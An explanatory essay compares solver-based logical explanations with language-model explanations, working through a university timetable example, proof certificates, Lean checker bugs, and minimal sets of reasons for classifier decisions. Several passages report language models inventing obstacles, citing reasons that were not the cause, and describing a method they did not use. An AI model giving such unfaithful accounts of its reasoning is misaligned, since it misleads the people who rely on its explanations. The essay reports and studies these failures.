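# Logical Explanations and Language-Model Explanations: What Each Guarantees and What It Costs

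## Two ways for a machine to explain its answer

Computer programs draw up rosters, screen loan applications and plan university degrees, and the people affected often want to know why they got the answer they did. Computer scientists have two main ways of producing an explanation. In the older one, people write the rules of a subject in a formal language and a program derives the answer from those rules, so the derivation can also serve as the explanation. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, say such symbolic methods were dominant from roughly 1965 to the early 1990s. In the newer one, a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, writes an explanation in ordinary words.

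A logician can prove that a derivation is correct relative to its rules, but someone has to write those rules down first, and for most subjects nobody has. A language model will explain almost anything, but without proof that its explanation is correct.

### A small timetable problem

A student asks a university's website, "Why can't I take Algorithms in semester 2?" Let *a* stand for the statement "the student takes Algorithms in semester 2", *d* for "the student takes Data Structures in semester 1" and *m* for "the physics lab moves to another time". Each statement is either true or false. The university has five rules, written using ¬ for "not" and ∨ for "or".

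| Rule | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | ¬a ∨ d | No Algorithms in semester 2 without Data Structures in semester 1 (the prerequisite) |
| R2 | ¬d | The department does not teach Data Structures in semester 1 |
| R3 | ¬a ∨ m | Algorithms clashes with the physics lab unless the lab moves |
| R4 | ¬m | The lab cannot move |
| R5 | (a limit on total credits) | There is a cap on credits per semester; this student stays under it even with Algorithms |

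A logic system would answer that Algorithms requires Data Structures in semester 1 (R1), and that the department does not teach Data Structures then (R2). It could equally have cited the clash with the lab (R3 and R4).

A language model might write, "The university limits how many credits you can take each semester, so Algorithms will have to wait until later in your degree." The model is right that the student cannot take the course and that the university caps credits, but the cap is not the reason for the refusal. A student who believes the explanation may drop another course to make room and then find Algorithms still closed.

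That reply is invented, but researchers have recorded real ones like it. In *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces*, Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2026) worked with the rules of a real bachelor's degree. They asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model they used in March 2025, why a plan did not put Programming Fundamentals in semester 3. The model replied that "doing so would violate prerequisite timing for other subjects". In fact, a plan with the course in semester 3 broke no rules and was exactly as good as the one the student had. The question was worded as if there were an obstacle, and the model made one up. The researchers also asked about semester 4, where eight rules did stand in the way. Although the prompt listed those rules, the model mentioned only three of them and added that "university rules may restrict when certain subjects can be taken". A current model would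 very probably get a problem with five rules right, but a problem that small lets the reader see exactly what is wrong with an incorrect answer.

### Rules, entailment and solvers

R1 to R5 form a knowledge base, the set of rules and facts, written in a formal language, from which a symbolic system reasons. *Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Barua, 2026) gives a classic small example, in which a program concludes Mortal(Socrates) from the fact Human(Socrates) and the rule that every human is mortal. A set of statements entails a conclusion, as the fact and the rule do here, if the conclusion is true in every situation where all the statements are true.

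One can check every situation in the timetable by hand, since three true-or-false statements allow only eight combinations. R2 rules out the four in which *d* is true, and R4 rules out two more, in which *m* is true. The remaining two differ only in whether the student takes Algorithms, and R1 rules out the one in which *a* is true. R5 rules out nothing further. In the one situation left, *a* is false, so the rules entail "not *a*".

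Nobody can do this for a real university. *TRACE-CS* (Vasileiou and Yeoh, 2024) describes a scheduler for a computer science degree with more than 200 courses and eight semesters. It uses one true-or-false variable for each course in each semester, so there are at least 1,600 variables, and the number of possible combinations has more than 480 digits. Its prerequisite rules have the same form as R1, except that the prerequisite may be taken in any earlier semester.

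Such a system relies on a solver, a program that decides whether formulas can be true together or whether one follows from others. To test whether the rules entail "not *a*", the solver adds *a* to the rules and searches for a way to make them all true. If there is none, the entailment holds. In the timetable, adding *a* forces *d* by R1, but R2 forbids *d*, so the rules entail "not *a*". A resolution proof records steps of roughly this kind. A solver is sound if every entailment it reports holds, and complete if it can find every entailment that holds. Barua says traditional symbolic reasoners have both properties within well-defined logical frameworks.

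Adding the unwanted thing and seeing what breaks is also a natural way to answer "why not" questions. *Why Not?* (2026), a paper on mission planning, uses this method when an operator asks why a schedule leaves out an order. The program forces the order in and checks whether any schedule can still satisfy all the rules. If none can, the explanation is a set of rules that conflict but would stop conflicting if any one of them were removed. If a schedule still exists, the explanation lists the other orders that would have to be dropped and says how much worse the new schedule would be. The student's question is of the first kind, because no rearrangement of courses makes Algorithms possible in semester 2.

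All of this depends on having the rules. Barua describes rule-based systems as brittle when knowledge is incomplete, noisy or available only in ordinary language, and refers to the work of encoding knowledge by hand by the field's term, the "knowledge engineering bottleneck". For example, the five rules don't cover a student's question about whether Algorithms is worth taking at all.

### How a language model produces text

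A language model takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, a model given "So long and thanks for" assigns "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. To generate text, the program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end, computes new probabilities for the longer text, and repeats until it picks a token that marks the end of the response.

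The probabilities come from training. Developers have the model predict each next token in a large body of text, and they adjust its parameters, the numbers inside the network, to make the correct token more likely. Llama 3.1 405B, for instance, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on over 15 trillion tokens. To make the model an assistant, developers train it further on instructions with good responses and on people's preferences between pairs of responses.

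A language model answers questions because answers tend to follow questions in the text it learned from. Advice about course registration often mentions credit limits, so a sentence about the credit cap is a likely continuation of the student's question, whether or not the cap is the obstacle.

A language model can do more than recombine familiar phrases. In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers looked inside the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku while it named the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found an internal representation of Texas, and when they swapped in the one for California, the output changed from Austin to Sacramento. The model was combining two facts, that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the capital of Texas. But plain text generation has no step that checks each sentence against the rules before the reader sees it.

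Language models do better on hard problems when they write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before answering. Users first obtained these chains by putting worked examples in the prompt, and developers later trained models to write them without being asked. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. Developers train it on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems, using reinforcement learning, which makes the model more likely to repeat whatever led to a correct answer. The program usually checks only the final answer, so training rewards the steps only when that answer is correct.

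*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) names OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 as products of next-token training followed by reinforcement learning, and reproduces this recipe on a toy task. A model trained from scratch had to tell whether a string of 50 zeros and ones contained an odd or even number of ones. Its training data mixed short solutions with long, step-by-step ones. The two stages together beat next-token training alone, and the model's responses grew longer during reinforcement learning.

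The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives two responses, adapted from real ones, to a riddle about something that is "dark as night in the morning light", lives up high until someone grinds it, and sits dry until it drowns. The model without a chain of thought answered "sugar cube" and then justified each line, explaining that a white cube looks dark once it is in the coffee. The reasoning model considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and settled on coffee beans. The extra text led to a better answer, but the worse answer also came with an explanation of every line.

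### Five properties of an explanation

An explanation is valid if its stated reasons entail the thing explained. R1 and R2 together pass this test. R1 alone does not, because it allows a situation in which the student takes both courses. The reply about the credit cap also fails, even though its reason and conclusion are both true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* explains that an argument with true premises and a true conclusion is still invalid if the premises could have been true and the conclusion false. A valid explanation can also rest on false reasons. If the model had written that Algorithms would put the student over the cap, that reason would have entailed the refusal but been false. Similarly, if a clerk had entered R2 by mistake, R1 and R2 would still entail the refusal, but R2 would be false.

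An explanation is minimal if its reasons are sufficient together but would not be if any were removed. All five rules together make a valid explanation that is far from minimal, while R1 with R2 is minimal, and so is R3 with R4. When Vasileiou and Yeoh had GPT-4.1 answer scheduling questions directly, it tended to list most or all of the applicable constraints, although they had asked only for the relevant ones.

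Statements or answers are consistent if they can all be true together. Suppose the student asks on Monday whether Data Structures is open in semester 1 and gets a yes, and on Tuesday learns that Algorithms is closed because the department does not teach Data Structures in semester 1. Tuesday's explanation is valid and minimal, but it is inconsistent with Monday's answer. A system that gave the credit cap as the reason every time could be consistent without ever giving a valid reason.

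An explanation is faithful if it reports what produced the answer. Anthropic's researchers found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths, one estimating the rough size of the sum and the other working out its last digit. When asked how it got 95, the model described carrying the 1, which is a correct method but not the one it used. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) defines faithfulness more strictly, requiring the steps to be correct as well. It seems better to judge faithfulness and correctness separately, because an explanation can have either without the other. If a model still blames the missing Data Structures course after someone has deleted R2 from its prompt, it was not relying on R2, however valid its explanation looked before. If the credit cap did make a model more likely to refuse, the reply about the cap is faithful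 but invalid.

Readability is how easily the intended reader can understand an explanation. The explanation "(¬a ∨ d), ¬d, therefore ¬a" is valid and minimal, but most students would get nothing from it. The reply about the cap is easy to read. Lera-Leri and colleagues measured readability with the Gunning Fog index, which estimates the years of formal education a reader needs. Their model-written explanations of degree plans scored about 21, which is more years of schooling than an undergraduate has had. An index like this is calculated from the text alone and does not test whether anyone understood it.

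### Three kinds of assurance

A deductive guarantee has no exceptions, provided its premises hold. If R1 and R2 are true, no student takes Algorithms in semester 2, and we can know this without surveying students. But *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) points out that such guarantees are relative to a formal specification, and a system can provably satisfy the specification without doing what its user meant.

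A statistical guarantee means that answers will be right at a stated rate. With a guarantee of 95%, a university that answers a thousand students should expect up to about fifty wrong explanations, without knowing which ones are wrong. The guarantee also depends on an assumption, usually that future questions will resemble those used to calculate the rate. Marra and colleagues list probability bounds among the alternatives when full certification is infeasible.

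A success rate measured on a test doesn't guarantee that the next explanation will be correct. Vasileiou and Yeoh put 550 questions to GPT-4.1 and graded the explanations by hand. They found that 54.1% were correct, with the rate falling from 62.0% when a question mentioned one course to 46.5% when it mentioned six. These results describe only one model on one set of questions. OpenAI has since released much stronger models, and Vasileiou and Yeoh expected that newer models might narrow the gap.

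The researchers' own system, which joins a language model to a solver, scored 100% on the same 550 questions. The solver is the reason to trust the rules the system cites on a new question, because it would cite valid reasons whatever the score had been. But a language model translates the student's question into logic, which the student confirms, and translates the solver's reasons back into English. The 550 successes are most of the evidence that the English is accurate. They don't support a statistical guarantee, because the researchers generated the questions rather than randomly sampling what students will ask. With a random sample, the perfect score would have shown with 95% confidence that the failure rate was below about 0.6%.

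## What a valid proof guarantees and what it costs

A formal proof is a list of statements, each of which is either an axiom of logic or follows from two earlier statements by the rule that A and "A implies B" together yield B. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, gives this definition, which the mathematician David Hilbert worked out about a century ago. A proof about the timetable may also use the rules in the knowledge base. Logicians call the permitted steps a proof system. A program can check each step from the shape of the formulas alone, without any information about what Data Structures is.

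### Soundness and completeness

Logicians write K ⊢ c when a proof system can derive the conclusion c from the knowledge base K, and K ⊨ c when K entails c. A proof system is sound if K ⊨ c holds whenever K ⊢ c does. It is complete if K ⊢ c holds whenever K ⊨ c does. Either property is easy to get without the other. A system that allows no inference steps is sound because it never derives anything K doesn't entail, and a system that can derive any formula is complete because that includes everything K entails.

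A solver for the timetable needs only one kind of step, resolution, which derives "A ∨ B" from "x ∨ A" and "¬x ∨ B". The step is sound because, when both premises are true, B must be true if x is true, and A must be true if x is false. A solver only needs to derive a contradiction from any set of such formulas that cannot all be true together, and resolution can always do this. Resolution is not complete in the full sense, since it cannot derive "a ∨ b" from *a*, even though *a* entails it.

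The solver refuted *a* earlier when it added *a* to the rules and found a conflict. These are the steps of that refutation in full.

| Line | Statement | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | Assumption: the student takes Algorithms in semester 2 |
| 2 | ¬a ∨ d | R1 |
| 3 | d | Resolution on lines 1 and 2 |
| 4 | ¬d | R2 |
| 5 | contradiction | Resolution on lines 3 and 4 |

Suppose some situation made R1, R2 and *a* all true. Because resolution is sound, line 3 would also be true in that situation, and *d* would be both true and false. That is impossible, so *a* is false whenever the rules are true, which is what it means for the rules to entail "not *a*". Conversely, if the rules entail "not *a*", no situation makes both the rules and *a* true, so resolution can find a contradiction.

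If the rules contradict each other, the solver can refute any assumption. Suppose a clerk adds a rule that every new student takes Data Structures in semester 1, so that the knowledge base contains both *d* and ¬*d*. The rules now entail both that the student cannot take Algorithms and that the student must. No situation satisfies the rules, so none can be a counterexample to either conclusion. It helps to have the solver test the rules for consistency before anyone queries it.

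### Certificates

The five lines in the table are a certificate, a record of the solver's result that a small independent program can check. The checker confirms that lines 2 and 4 are in the knowledge base and that lines 3 and 5 follow by resolution, which requires no search. The solver that found the proof may be a large program with many shortcuts, one of which may have a bug. If the bug produces an invalid line, the checker rejects it. An auditor at the university can therefore ignore how the solver works and trust only the checker, which may be short enough to read in full.

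Mathematicians do the same thing on a much larger scale. People, and now AI systems, write proofs in a programming language called Lean, and a core program called the kernel checks every step. Lean's users share a library of formal mathematics, mathlib, which contains nearly 300,000 theorems in 2.5 million lines of code (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). Lean's creator reports that one new checker can check the whole library in about 100 seconds (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*).

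### What the guarantee depends on

A checked proof shows that the conclusion is true if the rules are true, they cover the case and the checker is correct. The formulas must also be translated correctly, so that they mean what the reader takes them to mean. Some Lean developers now state such conditions explicitly. Comparator, a tool on the Lean package index Reservoir, checks whether an untrusted proof proves the intended statement using only permitted axioms. Its developers guarantee the result only if several assumptions hold, including that the Lean kernel is correct and that the untrusted code cannot escape its sandbox.

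A valid proof doesn't guarantee that its rules are true. If the department starts teaching Data Structures in semester 1 and nobody updates R2, the explanation stays valid and the checker still accepts the same five lines. The refusal happens to remain correct, because Algorithms still clashes with the lab. If the lab has also moved and nobody has updated R4, the university wrongly refuses the student, even though both proofs of the refusal are valid. Rechecking the proofs would not reveal the mistake, so someone would have to check the rules with the department.

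Mathematicians hardly have this problem, because they start from a few axioms that have barely changed in a century, whereas a university's rules are claims about the world and change every year. For reassurance that Lean's type of logic agrees with the usual set theory, Hales cites a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner. One can encode set theory in that logic and, with some extra axioms added to set theory, encode the logic in set theory.

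It is harder to tell whether the rules cover the case. In ordinary logic, a conclusion that follows from some rules still follows when more are added, so a missing rule cannot invalidate a proof that Algorithms is closed, but it can lead to a wrong answer that the course is open. If the clerk had forgotten to enter R1 and R3, the solver would have found a situation in which the student takes Algorithms, and the website would have reported the course as open. Exceptions cause a different mistake. If the dean can waive prerequisites, R1 is false for a student with a waiver, and someone has to rewrite it as "no Algorithms without Data Structures or a waiver".

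The rules in a proof can also be true and still be a poor guide to action. A student who reads R1 and R2 might persuade the department to open Data Structures in semester 1 and then be refused again because of the lab. The proof showed that its reasons were enough for a refusal, but it did not rule out other obstacles.

### When the checker is wrong

In July 2026 Lean's kernel, which checks its proofs, accepted an incorrect disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1. Ramana Kumar published the disproof, produced with AI assistance, on July 25. It also passed nanoda, an independent checker that another programmer had written in another language. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the kernel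 failed to check one part of certain definitions, so an ill-formed expression could go undetected there and lead to a proof of False, the statement that is never true. nanoda did check that part, but the version that accepted the proof was a week old and had an unrelated bug that let the expression through.

Any statement follows from False, just as it does from contradictory timetable rules. According to the release notes for Lean (2026), a malicious program could have used the bug to make the kernel accept any theorem. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False on July 28, and the developers pushed a fix an hour after the report.

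The logician Lawrence Paulson, in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Machine Logic, 2026), used the episode to argue against storing certificates at all. He compared the practice to towing a spare car in case of a breakdown, and here the spare had broken down too. He knew of no instance of an independent checker catching an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. He prefers Robin Milner's half-century-old design, in which the programming language itself ensures that only the rules of inference can create a theorem, so there is no need to keep the proof.

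Two days later de Moura reported that Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used an AI specialized in cybersecurity to look for more mistakes in the Lean kernel, and that nanoda caught every one found. The false disproof had also needed two separate bugs in two programs. Given this record, Paulson's comparison does not seem to hold in general, although users benefit from the second checker only if they keep both up to date.

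By October the Lean developers had added con-leche, a checker with a proof that it accepts only consistent mathematics if set theory is consistent. Claude models wrote the checker and its proof under Joachim Breitner's supervision. The official kernel checked that proof, so users still partly rely on the kernel, and de Moura notes that the compiler could have bugs too. The developers therefore also provide a Rust version, since two compilers are unlikely to share a bug. A false theorem would now have to get past several programs. For a university, an outdated rule is much more likely to cause an error than a faulty checker.

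### How hard deduction is

Finding a proof can take far longer than checking one. When the rules consist of true-or-false statements, deciding whether they entail a conclusion is coNP-complete. A problem is in coNP if every "no" answer has a short certificate, which for entailment is a situation where the rules are true and the conclusion is false. "Complete" means that one can quickly rewrite every other problem in the class as a question about entailment, so a fast method for entailment would give a fast method for all of them. "Yes" answers are harder to establish because a proof has to rule out every possible counterexample.

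Until recently many computer scientists went further and assumed the exponential time hypothesis. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a set of formulas, each joining three statements or their negations with ∨, can all be true together. Under the hypothesis, there is some c > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least $2^{cn}$ time on n variables. OpenAI announced a refutation in October 2026. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the new algorithm's running time as roughly $2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$, which eventually grows more slowly than $2^{cn}$ for any fixed c > 0. A Claude model found another such algorithm, published in Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026).

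None of this makes it faster to compute a timetable. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm is an exhaustive search on any input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. The degree scheduler has about 1,600 variables, and solvers usually manage problems of that size because forced steps, like the one from *a* to *d*, settle many variables without search.

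Entailment is harder to check when rules apply to "every" student or "some" course. Logicians write such rules in first-order logic, where entailment is only semi-decidable. Kurt Gödel proved in 1929 that every first-order entailment has a proof, so a solver that tries all possible proofs in turn will eventually find it. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can always determine when no proof exists. A solver that has run for a week without an answer may be about to finish or may run forever. The degree scheduler avoids this problem because it has finitely many courses and semesters, so true-or-false variables are enough.

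Even a small addition to a language can make reasoning in it much harder. In 1987 Hector Levesque and Ronald Brachman described a simple language for defining concepts, in which a program can quickly decide whether one concept includes another. They then added a way to narrow a relation, for example from "friend" to "friend who is a doctor", and the problem became at least as hard as propositional entailment. People who design a knowledge base therefore have to choose between a more expressive language and faster answers.

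### Very large proofs

Certificates can also be enormous. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek settled whether the whole numbers can be colored red or blue so that no three numbers of the same color satisfy a² + b² = c². Such a coloring exists for the numbers from 1 to 7,824, but not for those from 1 to 7,825. One example proves the first claim, but to prove the second, their solver had to rule out every coloring. The resulting proof took up about 200 terabytes, which is too long for anyone to read, although each step is elementary.

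AI systems have made large proofs common. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem with 13 million lines of code, about five times as many as mathlib. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London describes trying to compile it. His own machine soon ran out of memory, and he succeeded only after Anthropic gave him access to one with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. In principle anyone can check a certificate, but checking a proof this size requires a very large computer.

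### The labor of writing rules

The most ambitious attempt to write down the rules of everyday knowledge is Cyc, which Douglas Lenat started in 1984. Over about four decades, its staff entered millions of rules and facts, largely by hand, that people rarely bother to say, such as that nobody can be in two places at once.

In 2023 Lenat and the psychologist Gary Marcus argued that even a long chain of reasoning can be trustworthy if a program builds it by explicit inference, because a person can inspect every step and look up where each rule came from. In the case of the outdated R2, an auditor could see who entered it and when. Lenat and Marcus acknowledged that inference becomes much too slow in a language that can express anything people say in English, and described how Cyc's engineers worked around this with faster, specialized methods. They also thought that a trustworthy general AI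 would need to combine explicit rules with a language model.

One reply is that after four decades of work, Cyc could not handle nearly as wide a range of questions as a chatbot now does. Another is that the rules need constant upkeep, because somebody has to notice each time one stops being true. A person can also inspect every step of an argument and still not understand it, as mathematicians found in 2026.

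### How language models made formal proofs cheaper

Formal proofs used to take a great deal of labor even in mathematics, where the axioms are fixed. Hales says the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years and about 500,000 lines. Anthropic's agents produced their 13 million lines on Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, and by November the company could do it in 30 hours, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. Some projects still need people throughout. For *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP*=RE*, Lu, Deng and colleagues (2026) supervised agents for 63 days to produce 126,367 lines on a theorem in quantum complexity. They also corrected conditions and error bounds in the published proof.

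The Unique Games Conjecture shows how much a machine can now produce at once. A unique game has variables, each of which takes a value from a fixed list, and constraints that each tie two variables together, so that choosing one value determines the other. For example, the variables could be classes and the values days, with the day of one class determining the day of another. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes the conjecture, roughly, as the claim that satisfying many constraints at once can be extremely hard even if a poor approximation is acceptable. More exactly, the conjecture is that for any two small positive numbers ε and δ, if the list of values is long enough, it is NP-hard (at least as hard as 3-SAT) to distinguish games in which a share 1 − ε of the constraints can be satisfied from games in which no more than a share δ can be.

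OpenAI released a proof for Unique Games on October 6, 2026, in a batch of 722 papers by an internal model. According to the company's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took the equivalent of roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) lists 475 Lean files for Unique Games, covering the full statement. A formal proof has to include or import proofs of earlier theorems that an ordinary paper can cite, so the model also formalized the PCP theorem, a central result on how hard approximation is, and two later theorems that the argument uses.

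Around 45% of the papers came with Lean code, according to the Xena post, though in about 38 cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI warned in a notice, quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". It has since retracted three papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had a Lean version. This is modest evidence that formal checking catches mistakes that would otherwise be published.

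Proofs that take little work to produce help less with the timetable than with mathematics. In mathematics, a model can try a proof, have the checker reject it and try again without anyone's help. But no checker can reject R2 for being out of date. A language model could draft a university's rules from the course handbook far faster than Cyc's staff could have, but a person would still have to compare the rules with what the university does.

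### What a checked proof explains

The premises of the Unique Games proof entail its result, so it is a valid explanation, in the sense defined earlier, of why those games are hard. The day after its release, however, it had not helped anyone understand why. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, wrote that apparently no human yet understood almost any of the new proofs. He quoted messages from Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years. She found the accompanying paper "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help", with irrelevant citations and a construction she called "alien craziness". But when she asked OpenAI's Astra model about one central component, it assembled the claims she wanted from different parts of the paper.

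The Lean check does not cover that paper's prose. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that the Lean proof for another OpenAI result, on the equations of fluid flow, does not correspond to the written proof. A reader who wants reasons in ordinary language may therefore be reading an argument that no program has checked.

Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, believes results that Lean has verified, but in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) he calls this "basically an appeal to authority". In his view, he doesn't know a theorem is true until he has studied the proof and convinced himself. Other critics set a higher standard for proof itself. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, want a proof to be something people can share, understand and gain insight from. DeMillo and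 Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, argue that mathematicians come to believe a theorem by reading, criticizing and generalizing its proof. They fear that hundreds of unreadable papers will use up the limited attention mathematicians have for this work.

The Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, is the extreme case. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof as millions of lines of Lean, without an explanatory paper. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that two organizations, one of them responsible for Lean, declared "full confidence" in it a day later. The hypothesis is true, and mathematicians can build on it. If De Toffoli and Duede are right about the word "proof", Alpöge's code should not be called one, but the theorem would be no less certain. Their complaint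 is better understood as a complaint about explanation.

There has been some progress in making these proofs easier to understand. Within days of OpenAI's refutation of the exponential time hypothesis, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a version intended to be simple, and Computational Complexity recommends O'Donnell's to anyone who wants to understand the argument. For Unique Games, *What the Machine Invented* identifies the new device at the center of the proof, a way of encoding values so that random noise rarely disturbs an honest encoding but limits other encodings enough for an existing theorem to handle them. Someone who knows the field can use that short description, but would get very little from reading the 475 files.

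## Finding the smallest sufficient set of reasons

A proof is easier to follow when it uses only the rules it needs. The timetable has five rules, but a student needs only two of them to see why Algorithms is closed. A solver can find two such rules by removing rules and testing whether the remaining ones are still enough. The same method can explain the decisions of a trained classifier, such as a program that approves or refuses loans, even though nobody wrote down its rules.

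### Conflicts and corrections

If the student insists on taking Algorithms in semester 2, *a* must be true, and the five rules cannot all hold. A minimal unsatisfiable set is a set of rules that cannot all be true together with *a*, but removing any one of them would let the rest be true with *a*. The timetable has two such sets, {R1, R2} and {R3, R4}, and each is a minimal explanation of the refusal. The mission planner in *Why Not?* gives operators sets of this kind as answers.

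A minimal correction set is a set of rules such that dropping them all makes Algorithms possible and restoring any one makes it impossible again. The timetable has four: {R1, R3}, {R1, R4}, {R2, R3} and {R2, R4}. Dropping R2 and R4, for instance, lets the department teach Data Structures in semester 1 and allows the lab to move.

One set hits another if they have a member in common. A correction set has to hit every minimal unsatisfiable set, because any conflict it missed would still block the course. In the timetable, each correction set therefore contains one rule from {R1, R2} and one from {R3, R4}, which gives four correction sets. Each minimal unsatisfiable set also hits every correction set. {R1, R2} and {R3, R4} both hit all four, but {R1, R3} misses {R2, R4}. R1 and R3 cannot block the course by themselves, because giving up R2 and R4 would open it while R1 and R3 stayed in force.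 In general, the correction sets are exactly the minimal sets that hit every minimal unsatisfiable set, and the minimal unsatisfiable sets are exactly the minimal sets that hit every correction set.

The idea goes back to Raymond Reiter's 1987 theory of finding the fault in a broken machine. In that theory, a conflict is a set of components that cannot all be working, given what the machine did. A diagnosis is a minimal set of components that includes at least one from every conflict. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) describes how to treat explaining a classifier's decision as a diagnosis problem.

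Correction sets suit a student who asks "why not?" because she wants to take the course. A student who has read only R1 and R2 doesn't know about the lab clash, but every correction set shows that two things have to change. The solver can't determine which changes are realistic. A dean might waive the prerequisite (R1) but cannot put a student in two rooms at once (R3), so someone has to specify which rules can be changed. There may also be too many correction sets to list. Twenty separate pairs of conflicting rules make only twenty minimal unsatisfiable sets but over a million minimal correction sets, because each pair can be resolved by dropping either rule.

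### The deletion algorithm

To find one minimal unsatisfiable set, a program can start with all the rules and try dropping them one at a time. It drops a rule for good if the remaining rules still conflict with *a*, and keeps it otherwise. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) credits this approach to Chinneck and Dravnieks (1991). On the timetable, testing R1 to R5 in order takes five solver calls.

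| Call | Rule on trial | Rules tested with *a* | Conflict? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | R1 | R2, R3, R4, R5 | Yes | Drop R1 |
| 2 | R2 | R3, R4, R5 | Yes | Drop R2 |
| 3 | R3 | R4, R5 | No | Keep R3 |
| 4 | R4 | R3, R5 | No | Keep R4 |
| 5 | R5 | R3, R4 | Yes | Drop R5 |

The program ends with {R3, R4}, which must be minimal because removing rules can never create a conflict. The program kept R3 because R4 and R5 together did not conflict with *a*. R4 alone therefore cannot conflict with *a* either.

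If the program goes from R5 to R1 instead, it drops R5, R4 and R3 and ends with {R1, R2}. Both explanations are valid and minimal, and the order of the list determines which one the student reads. A university that didn't want to discuss its Data Structures timetable could put R1 at the top of the list, and its explanations would mention only the lab and still be minimal.

A minimal set may not be the smallest one either. Suppose a sixth rule closed Algorithms in semester 2. That rule would be a sufficient explanation by itself, but a program that tried removing it first would discard it, because the other five rules still conflict with *a*. The program would then end with two rules instead of one.

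### Explaining a trained classifier

A classifier uses an input's features, such as a loan applicant's income, to assign the input to one of several classes. Developers usually train it on past cases. The trained classifier may consist of thousands of numbers that nobody can read as rules, but they define exactly what it does, so a program can translate them into formulas for a solver and nobody has to write a knowledge base by hand. The solver can then prove that certain facts about an applicant lead the classifier to refuse a loan. It can't prove that refusing is good policy, because the formulas describe only the classifier and not lending itself.

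Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, give the standard definitions. Let κ be the classifier and v an input that it puts in class c. A set S of features is sufficient if every input that agrees with v on S is also in class c:

$$\forall x:\ \Big(\bigwedge_{i \in S} x_i = v_i\Big) \rightarrow \kappa(x) = c$$

An abductive explanation is a minimal sufficient set. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features such that changing only those features can change the class:

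$$\exists x:\ \Big(\bigwedge_{i \notin S} x_i = v_i\Big) \wedge \kappa(x) \neq c$$

Take a classifier that approves a loan if income is high and there is either no debt or a guarantor.

| Applicant | Decision | Abductive explanations | Contrastive explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income, no debt, guarantor | Approve | {income, debt}, {income, guarantor} | {income}, {debt, guarantor} |
| High income, debt, no guarantor | Refuse | {debt, guarantor} | {debt}, {guarantor} |
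| Low income, debt, no guarantor | Refuse | {income}, {debt, guarantor} | {income, debt}, {income, guarantor} |

The approved applicant has high income and no debt, which together guarantee approval with or without a guarantor. Her high income and her guarantor would also have been enough. To lose the loan, she would have to lose her high income, or take on debt and lose her guarantor. In every row, each explanation of one kind shares at least one feature with every explanation of the other kind, just as conflicts and corrections overlap. The low-income applicant has two abductive explanations, one of size one and one of size two. Both are minimal, and the deletion algorithm finds the larger one if it tries removing income first.

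A contrastive explanation guarantees only that some change to the listed features would alter the decision. If income were an amount in dollars, most changes to it might not reverse a refusal. Ignatiev and colleagues therefore add to the explanation the new values that would alter the decision and the features that must stay as they are. The applicant in the second row would learn that paying off the debt leads to approval as long as income stays high, whether or not there is a guarantor.

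The researchers computed such explanations for 3,755 predictions by XGBoost models, which add up the outputs of many decision trees, on 21 public datasets. Each explanation took 2.1 seconds on average, and a typical one named about two features to change and eight to hold fixed. When they tried to list all the closest inputs with a different prediction, the program hit its five-minute limit 428 times. *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI* (2026) also reports that changing fewer than two features, on average, was enough to flip a random forest's decision. This keeps the advice to an applicant short, but a small error in an application could also flip the decision.

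### How the difficulty depends on the model

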